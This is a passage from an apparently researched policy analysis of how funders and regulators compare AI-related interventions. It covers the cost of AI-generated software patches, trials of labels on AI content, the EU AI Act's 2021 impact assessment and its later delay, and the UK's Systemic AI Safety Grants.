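| Lacrosse | $7,800 | 1 | 2 | $7,800 |

The teams' correct patches add up to 99, more than the number of flaws repaired, because several teams often repaired the same flaw. This overlap makes the marginal cost of repairing another flaw much higher than the average cost. If each of Team Atlanta's 31 patches fixed a different planted flaw, the other six teams spent about $252,000 to repair 12 more, or $21,000 per additional flaw.

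Theori looks cheapest, but someone has to check its 43 wrong patches. If checking a patch costs more than about $260 of an expert's time, Trail of Bits becomes cheaper per correct patch. Most of Theori's errors occurred in bursts on one or two tasks, so a small change to its system might have prevented many of them.

Checking an AI's patches can cost far more than generating them. Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws, and the inputs that triggered them, to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts found 20 of them wrong. The 33 correct patches cost less than $4 each in model fees, while the experts' review took a person-week. If that week cost $4,000, each correct patch cost about $125, nearly all of it for the review.

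Newer models have improved on this result. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tests ten combinations of models and agent software on the same 63 flaws. The best combination repaired about 45. Among the patches that passed the automatic checks, about 20% were wrong for the best combinations and about 40% for the weakest. Some patches stopped a crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Each combination was run only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

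None of these costs includes the work of building the systems. The contest's prize pot alone was $30.5m, or more than $560,000 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws patched in the final. That money is relevant when a funder is deciding whether to repeat the contest, but not when deciding whether to use the finished systems, which are free to copy.

### Repairs in real software

After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to $1.4m more for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That averages $10,000 in prizes per flaw found, whether or not anyone repaired it.

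In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic and about 50 partners began a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, which uses Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in critical software. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had come to limit progress. The table compares the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May with later work by two of DARPA's finalists. The Anthropic figures come from the company's dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), a host of security mailing lists, and Woeste describes the finalists' work.

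| Programme | Flaws | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, reported by 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 9 | 36% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because maintainers may have had longer to act on the smaller batches. But time alone didn't clear the backlog. Seven months after Glasswing began, an outside researcher counted only 217 fixes from thousands of reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Any such count is probably too low, since some maintainers publish a fix without announcing it.

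Software flaws get repaired faster when the people who find them also help to fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a week in which the security company's engineers used OpenAI's models to help 19 open-source projects. They submitted 64 sets of changes, and maintainers had accepted 37 by the time of the announcement. These figures are the company's own and include new tests and features as well as security repairs. The announcement doesn't give the cost of the dozens of engineers who took part, so readers can't calculate a cost per repaired flaw.

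### From a repaired flaw to a loss avoided

A repair avoids a loss only if attackers would otherwise have used the flaw, and only for users who install the fix in time. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

loss avoided per repair = chance that attackers would have used the flaw × damage if they had × share of that damage the fix prevents

Suppose attackers would have used one in 200 of the repaired flaws, causing $10m of damage each time, and half of that damage would have fallen on users who install the fix in time. Each repair then avoids an expected $25,000 of damage, or about $3 for each dollar of the $8,300 it cost. If attackers would have used only one in 2,000, the return falls to about 30 cents per dollar. The contest measured the cost of a repair, but not the share of flaws attackers would have used, the damage from each attack, or the share of that damage a fix would prevent.

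Installing a fix can take a long time. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), which draws on a security vendor's report, gives a wait of three to five months between when a flaw is privately reported to maintainers and when a company has a working fix in place. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* quotes an official saying that patching software in health care takes 491 days on average. Part of the delay is sensible, because a patch can break something else and companies test it first.

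The chance of an attack depends on where the software runs. The vendor's report suggests asking whether a company uses the faulty code, who can reach it, whether there are signs that attackers are exploiting it, and whether other defences already block them. A funder could put these questions to a random sample of companies and use the answers to estimate the average loss avoided per repair. The funder should also record how soon someone else would have fixed each flaw, because the AI's patches added nothing for the real flaws from DARPA's final that maintainers had already repaired.

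### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling is easier to study with a randomised trial, because researchers can show the same article with and without a label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports such a trial with a probability sample of British adults, whom the researchers drew at random from the population instead of taking volunteers. Half saw a text labelled as AI-generated, and half saw the same text without the label. The label made people think the text was less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

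Some earlier trials found that labels lowered people's opinion of a text's accuracy or quality, while others found no significant effect on how people judged its credibility or quality. The British trial's researchers suspect the results differ partly because most samples consisted of volunteers, who may react differently from one study to the next.

An AI label can also reduce belief in accurate reports, because it describes how the content was made, not whether it is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises a 2024 trial of news headlines by Altay and Gilardi. Labels lowered trust even in headlines that were true or written by people, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text.

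Whether such a label does more good than harm depends on how many of the labeled posts are true and how many are false. Suppose a platform labels 1,000 AI-generated posts, of which 200 are false and 800 are true, and the label lowers the share of readers who believe each post by five percentage points. For every 100 people who read all the posts, the label prevents 1,000 false beliefs and 4,000 true ones. It does more good than harm only if a false belief does more than four times as much harm as a true one does good. A trial that tested only false posts would make the label look successful because it would not measure the loss of true beliefs.

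Labels might also affect unlabeled content. Readers who come to expect a warning on fakes may put more trust in a misleading photograph that a person took. Because of its design, an image experiment reviewed in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* could not test false posts with human-made images or harmless posts with AI-generated ones. In another study, participants correctly linked the label "AI Generated" with AI content but took "Deepfake" to mean that someone intended to mislead them, so a funder should treat each wording as a separate intervention.

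Evidence on sharing is weaker. One earlier trial found no significant effect of labels on whether people intended to share a post. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), which tested warnings that content was false, explains why stated intentions may not match behaviour. People in a survey don't scroll past posts as they would on a phone, and they face no social consequences for sharing something foolish. The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted a post before asking whether they would share it, and a question about accuracy can itself change what people share.

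### Why a trial result may not carry over

People outside a trial can respond to the intervention. A trial that uses planted flaws doesn't capture how attackers study new patches to learn what was wrong with the old code. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to install the fix. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview did this within hours for recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows, at about $2,000 per attack. If a company needs three months to install a patch, publishing it could raise the company's risk in the meantime. People who want to deceive can remove the label from AI-generated content or use a tool that never adds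 one. Tests of DNA synthesis screening have also found that it performs worse than policymakers assumed.

A trial's participants may differ from the people a policy would cover. Suppose a label lowers belief in false posts by 10 percentage points among people who follow the news closely and by 2 points among everyone else. If 80% of a trial's volunteers follow the news closely, the measured effect is 8.4 points. If only 30% of the public does, the average effect on the public is 4.4 points, and a ranking based on the trial would use an estimate almost twice as large as the real effect.

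Organisations volunteer too. The maintainers of aiohttp, a project in the Patch the Planet programme, fixed eight reported issues within hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have been much slower to take part. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five of them, partly because some thought their own staff were sufficient and others couldn't get permission. A success rate among eager projects is weak evidence of how well the tool would work at power stations that refuse to use it.

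A small pilot can also rely on scarce help that a large programme would need much more of. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Doing the same for thousands of projects would take far more people to check the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that monthly security messages to the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine to 70. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

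This bottleneck affects which intervention should get additional funding. In its first nine weeks, Glasswing reported about 25 flaws a day, while maintainers visibly repaired one or two a day. If maintainers are already working at full capacity, doubling the number of reports would prevent almost no additional loss and might make the most urgent flaws harder to spot. Paying for another maintainer could do more good, even if the tool that finds flaws has more impressive trial results.

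Trials also can't be large enough to observe rare disasters. Suppose one hospital in 1,000 has a fatal AI failure each year, and a new test halves that chance. A trial would need about 47,000 hospitals in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a catastrophe would affect a whole society, researchers have no comparison group. They can measure an earlier step, such as how often the test catches a dangerous error, but they need a model or a forecast to estimate how that step affects the chance of disaster.

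### What staged roll-outs could add

In a staged roll-out, everyone eventually gets the intervention, but those who get it later serve as a comparison until then. If a lottery sets the order, the comparison is as fair as in a randomised trial, and it covers ordinary use over months instead of a single week or survey. Patch the Planet had a growing waiting list in June 2026. Its organisers could have drawn lots to admit half of the waiting projects at once and the rest six months later. If the first group had repaired 70% of its known serious flaws by then and the second group 40%, the programme would have raised the repair rate by about 30 percentage points. Comparing projects that applied with projects that didn't would be less reliable, because applicants may be better run anyway.

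A roll-out can also show how attackers respond, if someone counts attacks on both groups. Suppose two groups of electricity companies each suffer 100 attacks a year, and the first then gets a new defence. Attacks on the first group fall to 60, but attacks on the second rise to 120 because criminals look for easier targets. Comparing the groups would suggest that the defence prevented 60 attacks a year, when the total fell by only 20. A comparison can also understate the benefit, for example when a repair to a shared software library protects the companies still waiting. Introducing the measure in whole regions or sectors at a time reduces both errors, but it leaves fewer groups to compare.

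Delaying an intervention leaves the groups that wait exposed. This adds little risk if the programme couldn't have served everyone at once, as with a waiting list, but a lot if the defence is cheap and the danger might arrive at any moment. In that case it may be better to introduce the defence everywhere and test variations of it, such as different deadlines for installing a patch.

### Why easily tested measures can rank too high

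Trials suit measures that act quickly on many separate people or programs and produce a countable result. A treaty or a new regulator has none of these features. A funder who credits measures only for effects shown in a trial can end up ranking a label above a liability law merely because nobody can randomise the law.

Suppose trials show that measure M avoids $2 of loss per dollar spent. Nobody has tested measure N, but advisers give it a 20% chance of avoiding $20 per dollar and an 80% chance of avoiding 50 cents. N's expected return is $4.40. Even if optimism bias has doubled that figure, the corrected return of $2.20 is slightly higher than M's. A funder who assumes that untested measures have no effect would choose M instead.

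The same bias can affect what a single programme counts. Flaws found are easy to count, repairs are harder, and prevented attacks are harder still. The Atlantic Council warns that efforts to secure open-source software will probably fail if they only find and report flaws and ignore whether projects can respond. It recommends also looking at the health of each project, for example whether its maintainers come from more than one organisation. These indicators resemble a trial result less than a count of flaws does, but they may be more closely tied to whether anyone installs the next fix in time.

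## How the European Union compared ways to regulate AI

When the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it also published an impact assessment in which officials rated five ways to regulate AI and explained why they preferred one. Officials usually compare possible laws on paper before proposing one, because a government can't run a trial of a law that covers a whole continent.

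The officials wanted to solve six problems. AI could endanger people's safety and violate fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Authorities lacked the powers and expertise to check AI systems. Companies didn't know how existing law applied to AI, many people distrusted the technology, and member states might each pass different rules. Only the first two are direct harms from AI. The others concern enforcement, adoption and trade within the EU, so an option could score well without preventing much harm.

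### Five options and a baseline

| Option | What the EU would do | AI systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Pass no AI law, but keep revising general laws on products and online platforms | None specifically |
| 1 | Create a "trustworthy AI" label that companies could apply for | Any whose maker wants the label |
| 2 | Pass separate laws for particular uses as problems appear | Those uses |
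| 3 | Pass one law with binding requirements | High-risk systems |
| 3+ | Add voluntary codes of conduct to Option 3 | High-risk systems, and others by choice |
| 4 | Apply the requirements of Option 3 to everything | All |

Option 2 was a set of system-specific interventions, while Options 3, 3+ and 4 were cross-sector. All the options except Option 2 used the same five requirements, which covered data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The comparison was therefore mostly about how many systems to cover and whether to make the rules compulsory. It couldn't show, for example, whether human oversight prevents more harm than better data.

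To decide which systems were high-risk, officials started with 132 uses of AI from a draft international standard and added others from public consultations and the European Parliament. They applied ten criteria, including how severe and reversible the harm would be, whether people could opt out, and how well existing law already prevented the harm. The resulting ranking of risks determined what the preferred law would cover, though officials acknowledged that "robust and representative evidence for harms inflicted by the use of AI is scarce".

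### How the options scored

Officials judged each option by its effectiveness in meeting four objectives, its efficiency, its fit with other EU policies and its proportionality. The table converts their written verdicts into the Commission's symbols, where 0 means no better than the baseline, + partly better, ++ better and +++ much better.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3+ | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
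| Safe AI that respects rights | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Legal certainty | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Enforcement | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Single market | + | + | ++ | +++ | ++ |
| Cost-effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fits other policies | Partly | Partly | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Proportionate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Commission chose Option 3+. A full multi-criteria analysis would have given the criteria numerical weights, but the Commission did not. On the four objectives alone, Option 4 has ten plus signs, Option 3+ has nine and Option 3 has eight. Adding plus signs is a crude test, but it shows that Option 4 lost because of its cost. The Commission argued that most of the extra systems Option 4 would cover posed little risk and didn't depend on public trust.

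Option 3+ scored one more plus sign than Option 3, for its effect on the single market. Its codes of conduct would let companies whose systems were just below the high-risk threshold show that they met similar standards. The Commission admitted that it didn't know how many companies would sign up. It counted the same uncertainty against the voluntary label in Option 1 but not against the codes, which is defensible. If few companies adopted the codes, the binding rules would still cover high-risk systems, whereas low uptake of the label would leave dangerous systems unregulated.

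The case against Option 2 was weaker. The Commission accepted that rules written for each use would probably limit the risks of that use better than a general law. It rejected this approach because new laws might come late, contradict one another and leave gaps. Those are good reasons, but officials did not estimate how much protection the tailored rules would add or the gaps would take away.

### What compliance would cost

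The European Commission took its cost estimates from its *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which outside researchers wrote. The researchers estimated the hours of work each requirement would create for an average AI system and multiplied them by a standard wage.

| Requirement | Cost per system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Supplier |
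| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Supplier |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Supplier |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Supplier, if it doesn't already ensure them |
| Human oversight | €7,764 a year | User |

The first three add up to €10,780. The Commission assumed that companies would do about a third of this work without a law, which left €6,000–7,000 per system. The Commission left out accuracy and robustness because a company has to make its product work anyway. An average system costs €170,000 to develop, so the law would add roughly 4% (the Commission rounded this to 4–5%). Some systems would also need an outside body to review their documentation, at €3,000–7,500 each.

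To estimate the total cost of compliance, officials started from a high forecast of €65bn of AI investment in the EU in 2025. If every system had to comply, the cost would be 4–5% of that, or about €3bn. They then assumed that 5–15% of systems would count as high-risk.

| Option | Compliance costs in 2025 | Cost of checking compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0–3bn, all voluntary | €0 |
| 2 | No estimate | No estimate |
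| 3 | €100m–500m | About €100m |
| 3+ | €100m–500m, or up to €3bn with voluntary codes | Slightly above €100m |
| 4 | About €3bn | €1bn–3bn |

The large gap between Options 3 and 4 comes mainly from the assumption that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The Commission had to guess this share because lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. If the true share were 30%, compliance under Option 3 would cost up to €1bn, which is still much cheaper than Option 4, so the order of the two options would not change.

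These totals leave out the cost of human oversight, which falls on users. At €170,000 each, €65bn would pay for about 380,000 systems, of which 19,000–57,000 would be high-risk. If each high-risk system had one user who spent €5,000–8,000 a year on oversight, the extra cost would be roughly €100m–460m a year, about as much as the suppliers' compliance costs. Oversight would cost more for systems with several business customers.

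The Commission also overstated the law's extra cost. It expected member states to pass their own AI laws if the EU did nothing, but left the cost of complying with those laws out of the baseline. The true extra cost would be lower if an EU law replaced several national ones.

The cost would burden small companies most. A supplier whose system also needed an outside review would pay €9,000–14,500. That is 5–8% of the yearly value added of an average small or medium-sized company, which the Commission put at €174,000. For companies with fewer than ten employees, it is 13–21%. The Commission planned free advice, lower review fees and supervised test schemes for small companies, but conceded that these would not fully offset the cost.

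### Benefits without numbers

The Commission defined efficiency as the ratio of benefits to costs, yet it gave none of the law's main benefits a monetary value. The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, in its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), reproduced the draft's summary of them:

| Benefit | Who gains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
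| More beneficial applications | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| Higher uptake of AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |

"Not directly quantifiable" meant that officials could in theory have calculated the amount, but only with much more data or many assumptions. They did cite a European Parliament study's estimate that a common EU framework for AI ethics could add €294.9bn to GDP by 2030. But that study compared EU action with separate national action, so its estimate couldn't help them choose between a label, a law for high-risk AI systems and a law for all AI systems.

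Part of the ranking can be justified without benefit figures. Option 4 would cost about €4bn–5bn a year more than Option 3, all of it spent on systems that officials had judged less risky. The extra cost would be worthwhile only if those systems caused billions of euros of preventable harm a year. Option 3 can't be compared with Option 2 this way, because Option 2 had no cost estimate either.

### The scrutiny board's objections

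The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the Commission's impact assessments before officials can proceed with a proposal. The Board discussed the first draft of the AI assessment in December 2020 and gave a negative opinion for three reasons. The draft did not explain how the law would interact with other plans, especially new rules on liability for damage caused by AI. It described the legal form of each option but not its precise content, and omitted some alternatives. It also left unclear how large the costs would be for regulated systems and whether they would keep small companies out of the market.

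In its detailed comments, the board questioned the basis of the ranking. It asked why officials had chosen four particular practices to ban, and how they could reliably identify high-risk systems when AI is complex, unpredictable and constantly changing. It also asked whether high compliance costs should shift the balance between preventing harm through regulation and compensating victims through liability law. Scoring each option separately can't answer that last question, because it is about the best combination of interventions.

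Officials rewrote the draft, and in March 2021 the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave a positive opinion. The board still found that the report did not justify its cost figures or give their sources, and it asked why the figures differed from those in the supporting study. The published version names the study and describes the method. The board did not list the missing benefit figures as a shortcoming in either opinion, although without them the claim of cost-effectiveness had no numerical basis.

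### The dispute over a €31bn estimate

Critics of the law soon produced a much higher figure. In a July 2021 report, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31bn over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Center's *A Quick Explainer of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) objects to the proposal's broad definition of AI and its extensive requirements for documentation, training and monitoring. The Center argued that the law would affect any company in the EU market that developed or wanted to adopt machine-learning software.

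The Commission's own numbers can produce the same total. All five requirements together cost €29,277 per system, or 17% of the €170,000 development cost. The high forecast of EU investment in AI adds up to €182bn for 2021–2025, and 17% of that is €31bn.

Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the supporting study, replied that the Center had misused their figures. The 17% applies only to a company that does none of the required work already, and only high-risk systems have to meet the requirements. If 10% of systems are high-risk, changing these two assumptions one at a time shows how much each affects the estimate.

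| Assumptions | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| All systems comply, and companies do none of the work already | €31bn |
| Only high-risk systems comply, and companies do none of the work already | €3.1bn |
| Only high-risk systems comply, at the Commission's 4% | €0.7bn |

The researchers had the better argument about the total, since the proposed law did not impose these requirements on most AI. But the Center had a stronger case about small companies. It estimated that a small company could pay up to €400,000 to put one high-risk system on the market, mostly for a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for developing and checking products. The supporting study estimated that setting one up costs €193,000–330,000, which is more than the average AI system costs to build.

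CEPS answered that many companies already have such procedures. The Commission made the same assumption about companies whose systems needed an outside review, and left the set-up cost out of its €6,000–7,000 figure. The assumption is reasonable for an established manufacturer of medical devices but less so for a start-up selling recruitment software. The two sides could have narrowed their disagreement by asking likely suppliers of high-risk AI whether they had a quality management system.

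### Duties that were not on the menu

The Commission designed its options for AI systems built for a specific purpose. A supplier would certify a system for a use such as sorting job applications, and a customer who substantially changed that purpose would take on the supplier's duties. This approach works poorly for a general-purpose model, which thousands of companies can adapt for different uses. A company that adapted the model would be responsible for its safety but might know little about how the developer had trained it. In a theoretical model by Laufer and colleagues, putting a weak rule on the adapting company alone can make the product less safe.

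ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the gap obvious. The next month the Council, which represents member states, proposed that some requirements should apply to general-purpose AI, but only after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The final Act, adopted in 2024, instead directly requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", in its narrower legal sense, if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

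The Commission did not redo its 2021 assessment for these duties. Lawmakers had expert advice, consultations and proposals from several governments, but no official comparison of options such as compulsory testing, a different threshold or a rule limited to incident reporting. The 2021 cost figures are of little use here because they are for an average system costing €170,000, while training a leading model costs many millions.

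Lawmakers also brought back measures that the Commission had discarded. The Commission had rejected a separate assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights because users would normally have to assess its effects on data protection anyway. The final Act requires this assessment from public bodies and some private users. The Commission had rejected a ban on predictive policing, but the Act prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality. Parliament and the Council thus passed a different option from the one the Commission had rated highest.

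### The Digital Omnibus

Compliance with the high-risk rules depends heavily on technical standards, which turn a requirement such as accuracy into tests a company can run. In 2021 the Commission assumed many of these standards would be ready in three to four years, before the rules took effect. The standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to simplify EU digital law. The changes to the AI Act have been in force since 27 July 2026.

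| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In 2021 the Commission presented regulation as a way to increase trust and so speed up AI adoption. By 2025 it was treating the cost of compliance as an obstacle to adoption. It claimed that the wider package, which also covers data protection and cybersecurity, would save up to €5bn in administrative costs by 2029. That figure doesn't measure the value of delaying the high-risk rules. The Commission supported the AI changes with a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment, so there was no new ranking of options to compare with the one from 2021.

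There is a good practical case for waiting for standards. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires, and may pay lawyers more than the estimated €6,000–7,000 without making its system any safer. But civil society groups objected that the package weakened protections for fundamental rights, and the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the delay. Some of the lost protection may be permanent, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly.

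Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm the rules would prevent, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of this, just as nobody had in 2021. Suppose compliance costs €7,000 per system, and a system launched before the new date never has to comply. The delay is then worthwhile only if the rules would have prevented less than €7,000 of harm over that system's lifetime. If confusion about the missing standards doubled the cost of compliance to €14,000 and halved the harm prevented, the delay would be worthwhile unless the rules could have prevented at least €28,000 of harm per system with standards in place.

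### Rare harms and fast-changing technology

This kind of assessment works best when the options share the same requirements but cover different numbers of AI systems. Officials can then multiply the cost per system by the number of systems, and even with rough figures they can rule out an option that costs about ten times as much as another. The method is much less useful for comparing different kinds of protection, especially against rare disasters.

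Suppose one high-risk system in 200,000 causes a disaster costing €5bn, and the rules halve that chance. They prevent an expected €12,500 of harm per system, which is more than the €7,000 cost of compliance. If the chance is one in two million, they prevent only €1,250 and aren't worth it on these grounds. The Commission planned to evaluate the law five years after it took effect, using indicators such as the number of serious incidents. If 40,000 new high-risk systems appeared each year without the rules, the chance of no disaster among five years' worth of systems would be 37% in the first case and 90% in the second. The absence of a disaster would therefore be weak evidence about whether the rules were worth their cost.

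Smaller incidents would accumulate faster than disasters, and the Commission planned to calculate their number as a share of the AI systems in use. That would help show whether recruitment software still discriminates, for example, but not how likely a disaster is.

The Commission prepared for some technological change by proposing a power to add new uses to the high-risk list without another law, after a consultation and a new impact assessment. Officials could use this power to add a new kind of recruitment tool, but not to regulate a general-purpose model before anyone had chosen a use for it. The Commission could have tested the options against a future in which a few companies supplied the models behind most AI products. It could have done so without predicting ChatGPT, and the test might have exposed the weakness of relying on each system's intended purpose.

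## How public and private funders chose projects

A funder that invites proposals may have to compare hundreds of unrelated ideas, most of them untried, whereas the European Commission compared five versions of one law. The UK's AI Security Institute chose among such ideas through an open competition. The OpenAI Foundation chose four areas itself, and Coefficient Giving published a list of research areas and asked for proposals on them.

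### The British competition

The UK government announced £8.5m for its Systemic AI Safety Grants at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, the AI researcher Shahar Avin was to lead the programme. The first phase would spend £4m on about 20 exploratory projects, each lasting 12 months and receiving up to £200,000. The other £4.5m was for later phases. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the most promising proposals would become longer-term projects and could receive more money.

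The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, wanted to collect ideas about the dangers AI poses to society, how to intervene and "how to prioritise such interventions". It also wanted to build a community of researchers, including groups it didn't yet know or had underestimated. Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* added a third goal of identifying promising mitigations that it could promote in later phases, so the first phase served partly to gather information to guide the second.

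Project leads had to work for an eligible organisation based in the UK, such as a university, a business or a charity. Partners abroad could join and receive up to 30% of a grant. The institute asked for work on risks likely to arise within two to five years and excluded work on making AI models themselves safer.

In its call for proposals, *Systemic Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute asked for projects that were "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable" and promised to prioritize concrete approaches to significant systemic risks. Feasibility and actionability resemble tractability, while relevance and the significance of the risk cover part of importance. Innovation comes closest to neglectedness, since an untried idea usually has little funding. The institute announced no weights for these criteria and left the details to separate guidance for applicants and reviewers.

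| Stage | Who decided | Applications remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Applications close, 26 November 2024 | | More than 300 |
| Sift, planned for 28 November to 5 December | More than 150 outside reviewers | 82 |
| Assessment, planned for January 2025 | A panel of experts | Not announced |
| Final selection | The institute | 20 |

About one application in 15 to the *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024) succeeded. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that ran the review, asked each reviewer for about three hours of work, which comes to roughly 450 hours in total, or 90 minutes per application. If three people read each application, they had half an hour each. Reviewers can recognise a weak proposal in that time, but they can't estimate how much loss a project would prevent.

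Such quick scores are unreliable near the cutoff. Suppose reviewers mark applications out of ten, and their marks for the same application have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of three marks then has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so an application that averages 6.9 may be as good as one that averages 7.2. The AI Safety Institute warned applicants that it might choose part of the shortlist at random, but it did not mention a lottery when it announced the results. A lottery among applications with nearly equal scores is fairer than relying on tiny differences. It would also let the institute check later what similar applicants achieved without its money.

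The panel, chaired by Siân John of the security company NCC Group, judged the shortlisted proposals on merit and potential impact. The institute then made the final selection based on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives. It could therefore pass over a highly rated proposal that duplicated another. This discretion is sensible when choosing a portfolio, but it means the 20 winners may not be the highest-scoring proposals.

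### Three of the winning projects

The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists every winner. Three of them show how varied the choices were:

- **Public order:** Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research, proposed to study AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and how to reduce the risk of public disorder.
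- **Health care:** Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree, a company that helps hospitals adopt AI, leads a project called CLIO on integrating language models into clinical work and overseeing them.
- **Privacy:** Shoaib Ehsan, Jack Stilgoe and Michael Milford lead PRIV-LOC, on AI models that can work out where someone took a photograph. A stalker could use such a model to find a victim, so the project covers ways to reduce the risk as well as measure it.

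All three begin with a particular setting and a recognisable danger. The hospital project also shows why the institute looked beyond models. Newton's Tree points out in *Member Spotlight Q and A with Newton's Tree*, an interview by CHAI, a coalition for AI in health care, that a tool can be technically secure but clinically unsafe. A clinically valid tool can also cause harm if staff use it incorrectly, which improving the model would not prevent.

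The full list includes more basic research than the call's emphasis on action might suggest. Six of the 20 titles mention AI agents or agentic AI, and several of those projects study how agents compete or cooperate, one of them using games. Another project applies a philosophical theory of hard choices to AI. The results could matter a great deal, but it would take several more steps to turn them into a measure that a hospital or a bank could adopt. The reviewers and the institute evidently accepted some proposals because they could improve understanding. Universities take part in 17 of the 20 projects, although businesses and charities could also apply.

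Only one project title refers to learning from AI incidents across sectors. In that project, Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate and learn from failures. The work is clearly needed, since *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, finds that the UK still has no effective system for reporting AI incidents. Macrae's grant funds research into how such a system could work, but the government would have to decide separately whether to build one.

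### What the projects have produced

The clearest result so far is a report from the Alan Turing Institute in February 2026. It probably came from the grant, since its subject, organisation and timing match and Stockwell presented the findings. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) explains that the researchers want the government to adopt an AI-specific crisis strategy, with clear rules for responding when people use AI to mislead the public during an emergency. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* quotes Stockwell's warning that the country is "not currently equipped" for the threat.

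AI-driven information threats accompanied at least 15 major crises around the world between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. The count shows that the problem recurs. To value the strategy, a funder would also need to know how much worse the false content made each crisis, which the count doesn't measure.

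A £200,000 study doesn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. Suppose disorder after false reports costs £50m a year, a crisis strategy would cut that by 5%, and the study raises the chance that the government adopts one by ten percentage points. The study would then prevent an expected £250,000 of losses in the first year, before subtracting the expected cost of running the strategy.

The privacy project probably produced *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers the same subject and has Ehsan among its authors. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper by other researchers that proposes a method for stopping AI models from revealing a photograph's location, cites it. The citation is an early sign of influence, but it doesn't show that anyone's photographs are safer.

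The grant terms should make more results available. Recipients had to send the institute quarterly updates and a final report, and the institute could withhold payments if these were late or poor. Recipients also had to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public, and to release any software under an open-source licence.

### The missing second phase

The institute defined success in the first phase mainly as finding promising directions for larger grants and creating a shared understanding of the field. At the end of May 2026, two years after the government announced the programme, the AI Security Institute advertised no second phase, and there was no public sign of the larger grants. Its grants page still described the 20 projects as under way, although they were due to start in February 2025 and last a year, so the page may have been out of date.

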